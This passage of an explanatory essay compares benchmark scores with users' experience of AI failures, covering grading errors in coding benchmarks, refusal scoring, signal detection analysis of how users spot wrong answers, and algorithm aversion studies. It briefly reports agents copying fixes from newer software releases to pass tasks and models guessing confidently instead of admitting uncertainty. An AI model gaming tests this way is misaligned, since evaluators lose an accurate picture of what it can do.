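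The gap was about 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single benchmark score might therefore overstate a model's usefulness far more for some users than for others. But Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer could also explain the pattern.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the result became statistically insignificant when the analysis included only models that had led the field at release.

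A maintainer's standard isn't right for everyone. A maintainer has to work with the code for years, but someone who needs a script to run once may not care how it is written. A professional code reviewer could therefore call a model unreliable because of changes that a benchmark counts as successes, while a hobbyist could agree with the benchmark.

Newer benchmarks aim to measure more than whether code passes tests. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes Senior SWE-bench, which ranks models by a "tasteful solve rate". Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. The tasks differ from METR's, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap has narrowed. Snorkel also caught agents copying fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair, and dropped five tasks from the score. Tests that only run the code would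 count a copied fix as a success.

### Good work that the scorer rejects

There is strong evidence that tests also reject good work, which can make benchmark scores too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

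In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't specify. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

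METR's figures don't necessarily contradict this. The maintainers reviewing for METR looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. But OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. It also counted tasks whose tests *could* reject a valid solution, whereas the maintainers judged solutions that models had actually written. Even if METR had chosen the 27 problems at random, which it did not, its result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

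SWE-bench Verified also inflates scores because its problems and solutions are public. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some of them from memory, and a model that has seen the answer can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter it had memorized from the software's release notes, which the tests required but the task description left out.

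OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the advice after an audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete fixes passed. The leading score had reached 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks.

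Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of marking error by having an AI judge review solutions to 30 tasks from each benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the judge found that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The 24% rate can't hold for every model on the whole of SWE-bench Pro, because a perfect model would then score 76%, and models had already reached 80.3%. The 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, the judge may have made mistakes, or the best models may have learned what the tests check. But a low error rate for DeepSWE is plausible, because its graders, as Epoch AI describes them, check what a program does instead of how it was written.

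Without such an audit, the pattern of failures can still suggest a fault in the benchmark. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers to suspect the task or the grader before the model when the model fails every one of many attempts at a task. A user who has the model's answers can also look for such faults by reading a few that the grader failed and a few that it passed.

### What each failure costs

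A benchmark score usually counts every failure equally, while users care how much trouble each failure causes them. Suppose model A fails 4% of requests, but its mistakes are obvious and take a minute each to fix. Model B fails only 2%, but its mistakes take an average of 30 minutes each. Multiplying the failure rate by the average time to fix a failure gives the expected repair time per request, which is 0.04 minutes for A and 0.6 minutes for B.

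| | Failure rate | Average cost of a failure | Cost per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Model B | 2% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

Model B has the better score but loses its users 15 times as much time. It would be the better choice only if its failures took users 2 minutes or less on average to deal with.

The average can also hide how the lost time is spread across failures. If 19 in every 20 of model B's failures wasted no time and the other wasted ten hours, the average would still be 30 minutes per failure. Only one request in 1,000 would then waste ten hours, and about 95% of people who send 50 requests would never have that happen.

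Rare, serious failures are as hard for testers to measure as for users. A failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks would appear once, on average, in a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, and 37% of the time it wouldn't appear at all. How much a failure matters also depends on the user. A wrong date takes seconds to fix in a draft that an editor will check, but in a court filing it could lose the case. No single weighting suits everyone, so it would help if benchmark developers published failures by kind, as METR did with the maintainers' reasons, so that readers could apply their own weights.

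### Refusals and hedged answers

An answer of "I don't know" doesn't help the user, but it doesn't mislead them either. Most benchmarks give it zero, the same score as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that answers "I don't know" when unsure and one that always guesses. The second scores higher under right-or-wrong grading because some of its guesses are correct. Kalai and colleagues argue that tuning models for such tests encourages confident false answers, and that adding a few specialised tests won't help unless the main benchmarks also stop penalising expressions of uncertainty.

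A benchmark can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). With no deduction, any guess is worth making. The chance must exceed 50% with a deduction of 1 point and 75% with a deduction of 3 points.

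*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. The models are told to answer only if confident, and they have no web search or other tools. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most right answers, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% but ranked first, with a net score of 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 answered wrongly on 81% of the questions it did not get right, or about 49% of all questions, so its net score was about −10.

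The ranking still depends on the scoring rule. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Claude Fable 5.1 first for right answers, with 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score, with 54 against Fable's 46. From the published figures, Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and Gemini about 5%. Gemini gave about 59% right answers, and on most of the rest it declined or gave a partly correct answer. The two models compare as follows under different deductions:

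| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

The models tie at a deduction of about 0.54. Fable would be better for someone who can check answers quickly, and Gemini for someone who will act on them unchecked. These error rates don't apply to everyday use, though, because the benchmark's makers chose questions that are hard for leading models.

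The net score has a weakness too, since it can rank a model highly even if a user who needs answers would call it useless. A model that declined every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth of 36 at the launch. No real model came close to declining everything, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

Hedged answers are harder to score. Under the benchmark's rules, an answer that is accurate but less precise than the answer key, such as "25" for 24.8, counts as partly correct and neither gains nor loses points. The "not attempted" category is only for replies that give no answer. So a wrong figure with a warning to check it would presumably lose a point, just like one stated confidently, even though the warning might keep the user from relying on it.

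A benchmark can also withhold all credit because of one severe error. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, work that contains a material falsehood gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. A lawyer might well agree with that rule, but someone who only wanted a first draft might find it too harsh.

What the user counts as a failure needs the same scrutiny, even if the user judged every answer correctly. If two of the five failures in 40 requests were refusals, the rate of wrong answers was three in 40, or 7.5%, which is much closer to the benchmark's 5%. But if the benchmark counted refusals as failures, all five should be included, and the user's failure rate is still 12.5%.

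## How well users tell wrong answers from right ones

Even with the same definition of failure, a user's estimate of a model's failure rate can differ from a benchmark's, because the user has to notice each failure. Users may miss a wrong date in a well-written summary or mistake a correct but surprising answer for an error. Psychologists developed signal detection theory for problems such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. It separately measures how well a person can tell wrong answers from right ones and how much evidence they need before calling an answer wrong. Two users with equal ability can reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one needs less evidence.

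### Suspicion and thresholds

Suppose every answer leaves the reader with some amount of suspicion, from none to complete disbelief. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some errors read smoothly and some correct answers sound odd. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with the one for wrong answers further along the scale. The reader sets a threshold and flags everything above it as wrong, which gives four possible outcomes:

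| | Reader flags the answer | Reader accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Answer is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the reader flags. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of right answers that the reader flags. With a lower threshold, the reader flags more wrong answers but also more right ones. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds of mistake.

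*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A reader with a d' of 0 can't tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reader with a high c needs a lot of evidence before calling an answer wrong. Both formulas assume bell curves of equal width.

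The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the usual rule to people who check AI-assisted work. If p is the true failure rate, the reader should flag an answer when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

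β* = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The harm from each mistake includes the benefit the reader would have had from judging that answer correctly. At a true failure rate of 5%, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the optimal threshold β* is 19 if the two mistakes are equally harmful. A reader with a d' of 1.645 who used this threshold would catch only about 17% of the errors, and would be right not to flag the rest. If a miss were 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the same reader should catch 79% of the errors, even though this means rejecting 21% of the good answers.

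### Opposite verdicts on one model

The user flags a share H of the wrong answers and a share FA of the right ones. The perceived failure rate, q, is therefore

q = p × H + (1 − p) × FA

Two users of a model with a true failure rate of 5% might both have a d' of 1.645, even though one is wary and the other easy-going.

| | Wary user | Easy-going user |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
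| Criterion (c) | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Wrong answers flagged per 1,000 requests | 25 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged per 1,000 requests | 48 | 10 |
| Perceived failure rate | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 66% | 43% |

The wary user thinks the model fails more often than its benchmark rate of 5%, and the easy-going user thinks it fails much less often. Both users may have reasonable thresholds. By the formula for β*, the wary user's threshold is best if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm, and the easy-going user's is best if a miss is about 1.6 times as bad. A lawyer and someone planning a holiday might well differ that much in how they weigh the two errors.

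The threshold could also explain the whole disagreement in the running example. A third user with the same d' might flag 64% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. That user would think the model fails 12.7% of the time, or about one time in eight, when it actually fails 5% of the time.

Because most answers are right, false alarms affect the perceived failure rate much more than missed errors do. At a true failure rate of 5%, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate raises the perceived rate as much as a 19-point rise in the hit rate. If the wary user missed every error, they would still perceive a failure rate of 4.75%, close to the benchmark's 5%. A user whose estimate matches the benchmark may therefore be complaining about entirely different answers from the ones the scorer marked wrong.

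False alarms can also hide most of an improvement from users. Suppose the operator cuts the true failure rate from 5% to 1% while the wary user's habits stay the same. The perceived rate falls only from 7.3% to about 5.5%, and nine in ten of the remaining flags are false alarms.

### Working back to the true rate

If someone knows a user's H and FA, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true failure rate:

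p = (q − FA) ÷ (H − FA)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the wary user, it gives (7.25 − 5) ÷ (50 − 5), or 5%, which is the correct rate.

The answer depends heavily on who did the flagging. In the running case, the user counted five failures in 40 requests, or 12.5%. With the hit and false-alarm rates of the three users described above, that tally would imply very different true rates:

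| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 48% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 64% | 10% | 5% |

When H is close to FA, the correction becomes unstable, because it divides any error in q by the small difference between them. A one-point error in q becomes an error of 2.2 points in the estimate if H is 50% and FA is 5%, but 20 points if H is 30% and FA is 25%. If H and FA are equal, the user flags the same share of answers whatever the model's true error rate, so that rate can't be calculated from q.

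The correction magnifies the chance error in a short tally in the same way. The 95% interval for five failures in 40 requests was 4.2% to 26.8%. After correction with the wary user's H and FA, the interval runs from 0% to 48% (the calculated lower limit is negative, which in practice means zero).

When failures are rare, a small error in FA can greatly distort the estimate of the true failure rate. If the wary user's false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 5%, a perceived rate of 7.25% would imply a true rate of 9%, and if it were 7%, a true rate of 0.6%. An error in H matters less. If H were ten points higher or lower, the estimate would be 4.1% or 6.4%.

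The earlier formula for a benchmark's measured score is this one counted in successes instead of failures, so benchmark results need the same correction.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known study of whether people notice these errors, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), covers only older models. It tested 32 models, none newer than GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. People, most of them non-experts, then marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. According to Futurism, participants misjudged the accuracy of answers 10% to 40% of the time.

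Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check, but they often accepted wrong answers to other questions. As questions got harder, the models made more errors but participants did not reject more answers, so the true failure rate rose further above the perceived rate.

Zhou and colleagues also found that newer models avoided fewer questions. Early models often produced text that was plainly not an answer. Models with further training to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead, so people overlooked some failures that would once have been obvious. GPT-4 hardly ever declined to answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that most leading models still rarely decline difficult factual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience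 suggest that it is an exception.

A more recent experiment allows a direct calculation of H and FA. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different kinds of explanation. Their acceptance rates convert into these figures:

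| What participants saw with the problem | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 46% | 25% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 42% | 26% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

People who saw only the answer were barely better than guessing. Their H and FA differed by six percentage points, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would multiply any error in their perceived rate by about 16.

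In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer (54%), but accepted more of the right ones (75% against 60%). They also told right answers from wrong ones (measured by d') at least as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. The two groups differed in response bias (c), because the full reasoning made people less inclined to call any answer wrong. These results don't fully support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference. With only about 100 wrong answers per group, the differences between kinds of explanation could also be due to chance.

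Knowing the subject made a larger difference. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly. Those who might have solved the problem with more time judged 47% correctly, as did those who had no idea how to solve it.

Professionals also miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

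| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The last column gives a minimum for H, because a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. The researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine, but not how often a real product misleads them.

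*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It adds that people defer more to the AI when its output is harder to check.

Clinic records show what people did with advice, which is only indirect evidence of whether they noticed errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in Kenya, in which clinicians could ask GPT-4o for advice. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48 (42%). That 42% doesn't measure how often clinicians spotted harmful advice, because they made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all consultations. Many may have ignored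 the harmful advice without recognising it as harmful.

Cardiologists seem to have done better in a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model, and doctors working with the model identified most such errors. However, the count relies on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they all missed.

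None of these figures gives the H and FA of an ordinary chatbot user in late 2026. Half the answers in the exam study were wrong, so people had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who uses a model that fails 5% of the time may flag far fewer answers. The mistakes that remain in newer models may also be harder to spot than those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1.

### Fluent errors and surprising truths

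The answers also affect how well a user can judge them. If errors are fluent and plausible, the suspicion curve for wrong answers moves towards the curve for right ones. H falls, and the user judges the model to be more reliable than its score indicates. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes how readers, including people who write about AI for a living, miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained several made-up or misattributed quotations.

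Readers can mistake a convincing explanation for a correct one. In the exam study, people who found the model's reasoning helpful judged 87% of the answers to be right, though only about half were. Overall, 56% of their judgements were correct. When people found the reasoning unhelpful, they judged only 36% of the answers to be right, and 67% of their judgements were correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites participants in another study who thought a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

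Whether people notice a wrong answer also depends on how they work with it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) followed 77 people through three tasks with a chatbot whose replies contained planted misinformation. Those who absorbed little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the replies and then work more independently, while those who absorbed more kept going back to the replies throughout. Someone who skims an answer and pastes it has little chance to become suspicious, so they could honestly report almost no failures.

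Unfamiliar but correct answers have the opposite effect. They move the curve for right answers towards the curve for wrong ones, which raises FA and makes users judge the model less reliable than its score suggests. A programmer may reject working code because it uses a function they have never seen, and someone who learned an outdated fact may count the current one as an error. Because most answers are right, these mistakes can raise the perceived error rate a lot. If one right answer in 20 looks wrong to the user, that alone adds nearly five percentage points.

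*The Decision to Verify* calls users' rejection of correct answers understudied. Peh and colleagues point out that a test which counts only the errors people catch gives a high score to someone who doubts everything. They recommend placing true but surprising statements among the errors, so that the test also measures false alarms.

### When a model's confidence is worth more than accuracy

Users can tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a model shows more confidence in the right ones. Researchers call a model's ability to do this metacognitive sensitivity. They often measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is no help, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

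Telling wrong answers from right ones differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and average accuracy. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to check.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out when an AI can make up for lower accuracy with confidence that better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In their model, the user follows the AI when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Suppose the user and the AI are each right 55% of the time on their own, and the AI's AUC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, is 0.99. At the best threshold, about 95% of the AI's right answers are above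 it and 95% of its wrong ones are below. The user gets 52% of all questions right by following confident answers. They answer the other 45.5% of questions themselves and get 55% of those right, which adds 25 points and brings the total to 77%.

If an AI is right 66% of the time but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right, this user can get no more than 66% accuracy from it. A less accurate AI with more informative confidence loses its advantage if the user is only guessing, because the user should then always follow the more accurate AI.

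To test the theory, 110 people watched animations of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. Each person then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The last column applies Li and Steyvers' formula to an ideal user who has a 55% chance of being right on each question.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy with the AI | Ideal user's accuracy |
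|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

The least accurate of the five AIs helped people more than three of the others did, so a user may have good reason to prefer a model with a lower benchmark score. But the conditions made it easier to learn how to interpret the AI's confidence, because participants saw it as a number and learned the correct answer after each of 100 rounds.

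Real models separate their right answers from their wrong ones imperfectly. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies that mostly found AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In their own simulation with an AUC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. They suggest that models should express doubt instead of withholding answers, so that users get the information with a warning.

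A warning that an answer may be wrong helps only if its wording reflects the model's actual confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when researchers matched the style of each explanation to the model's confidence.

### A test of the theory on people taking AI advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used signal detection theory to model how people take advice. If a person is right with probability h alone and the AI with probability m, their accuracy after receiving advice is

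h × m + h × (1 − m) × (1 − f) + (1 − h) × m × a

When the person and the AI disagree, a is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and f is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The three terms cover cases where both were right from the start, cases where the person rejects wrong advice, and cases where the person accepts right advice. The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with.

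The rates come from ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and judging news headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the right advice, which gives a d' of only 0.43.

These rates apply only to disagreements, which made up about a third of cases. If people accepted the advice whenever it matched their own answer, they rejected roughly 45% of all wrong advice and 18% of all right advice. At these acceptance rates, someone who is right 70% of the time and takes advice from an AI that is right 77% of the time would be right about 75% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

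Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 points on average. Across datasets, kinds of explanation and levels of skill, the signal detection model correctly predicted which method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

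That test is less demanding than it sounds. The predictions used acceptance rates from the same data. Also, always predicting that the tie-break method would win would have been right in all ten main comparisons and in at least 11 of the 16 in which the AI explained its advice.

The signal detection model is more useful for showing why people go wrong. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People were poor at telling good advice from bad (measured by d'), but they could have done much better by accepting more of the AI's advice. Explanations did not consistently improve d' or make people more willing to accept advice. Most of the AIs were classifiers that chose between two labels, so the rates may not apply to chatbots, which people often consult because they have no answer of their own.

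### Where the theory fits poorly

Signal detection theory treats every answer as right or wrong, but a user may receive a report that is mostly sound with one bad paragraph. Two users who notice the same mistake might disagree about whether the report is a failure. This difference in their standards for the work would look like a difference in their thresholds for suspicion. Asking users to mark individual claims would help, but it would give a failure rate per claim, not per request.

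Users also discover some errors late. A bug may surface weeks after the model wrote the code, so H for a given batch of answers rises with time. If a user compares last week's answers with last spring's, the model may seem to have improved only because the user hasn't yet found last week's errors. Checking can also reverse a false alarm, since a user who looks up a suspicious answer and finds it correct should no longer count it as a failure. H and FA therefore depend on whether they describe first impressions or final judgements.

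The assumption that the two bell curves have the same width is doubtful too. Some errors are obvious and others invisible, so suspicion probably varies more for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose the curve for wrong answers is twice as wide. The wary user could still catch 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, for a d' of 1.645, but a user with a false-alarm rate of 1% would now catch 37% of errors instead of 25%. The formula would give that second user a d' of about 2, so they would seem better at spotting errors even though only their threshold differs.

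The hardest problem in practice is that each user encounters few errors. A user who makes 40 requests to a model that fails 5% of the time will get two wrong answers on average. If the user catches both or neither, H is 100% or 0%, and z is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of right answers. For a user who flagged two of the 38 right answers, d' would then be about 2.5 if they caught both errors, 1.5 if they caught one and 0.6 if they caught neither.

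Measuring one user's hit rate (the share of wrong answers they recognize as wrong) to within about ten percentage points either way takes roughly 100 wrong answers. At a 5% failure rate, a user would have to make about 2,000 ordinary requests to see that many. Researchers can shorten the process by planting errors, but people who see many errors, or know that someone has planted them, may become more suspicious than they are in everyday use.

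## How people judge an adviser they have seen make mistakes

Two users can agree that a model failed on five of the same 40 requests and still disagree about whether to keep using it. Each has to decide what the failures imply about the next request, and how the model compares with the alternative, usually their own work or a colleague's. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. But an error is evidence, so losing trust after one is a bias only if people react more strongly than the evidence justifies, or treat a machine's errors differently from a person's.

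### Watching a better forecaster make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. The model forecast the same outcomes from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

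The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they judged students, and 90% to 97% larger in two studies where they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing the human forecaster's results did not significantly reduce bets on the human. In the first study, betting on themselves lowered people's average bonus from $1.78 to $1.38.

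Of the 741 people who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies. Pride in their own forecasts doesn't fully explain this, because seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger.

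In the largest study, 1,036 people ranked states, and their answers help to separate reasonable learning from bias:

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average error, in ranks | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Error estimated by people who had seen neither perform | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Error estimated by people who had seen both perform | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| States ranked exactly right, out of 50 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Number expected by people who had seen neither perform | 30.4 | 16.7 |
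| Number expected by people who had seen both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |

At first, people expected far too many perfect forecasts from both the model and themselves. Seeing the actual forecasts roughly halved those expectations, which was reasonable, though they were still too high. The estimates of average error are harder to defend. People who had seen no forecasts estimated both errors about right, while those who had just seen both sets of forecasts overestimated the model's error by about half but estimated their own correctly.

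Some people also chose not to bet on the model even though they expected it to do better than they would. Among those who expected it to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, but only 55% if they had.

These results may not fully apply to chat models. A numerical forecast is almost never exactly right, so participants saw the model make errors repeatedly. A chat model that fails 5% of requests gets most of them entirely right. Dietvorst and colleagues also say they don't know whether the effect would persist if the algorithm were many times more accurate than the person.

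### Advice from an algorithm that has not yet erred

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to an algorithm than to other people when they had not seen either make mistakes. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

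A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Within each experiment, everyone received the same advice, and only its label differed.

| Task | Participants | Weight if labelled as an algorithm's | Weight if labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
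| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When 119 academic researchers tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they expected people to give the algorithm *less* weight.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the state-ranking task from the 2015 studies but showed no past results. Of the people choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. People seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it fail. Someone who has only read a model's benchmark score is like Logg's participants, while someone who has used the model for months is more like the participants in Dietvorst's studies who had seen the model perform.

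People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received advice from one randomly chosen person, and others from an algorithm that averaged the estimates of 314 people. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the single person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

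Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals were less open to advice than the public and gave it little weight, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were also less accurate than the public's. But accuracy was compared on only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. An expert who ignores a model's advice on a subject they know well may be right to do so.

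### What two meta-analyses leave of a general aversion

Two large reviews published in 2025 combined experiments comparing responses to AI with responses to people. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses in standard deviations. Here a negative value means people favoured the human. If the responses follow bell curves, a d of −0.2 means a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 44% of the time.

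Qin, Zhou and colleagues, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when they both think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for it to consider an individual's circumstances. The average effect size (d) was 0.27, in favour of AI, where both conditions held, and −0.50 otherwise. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

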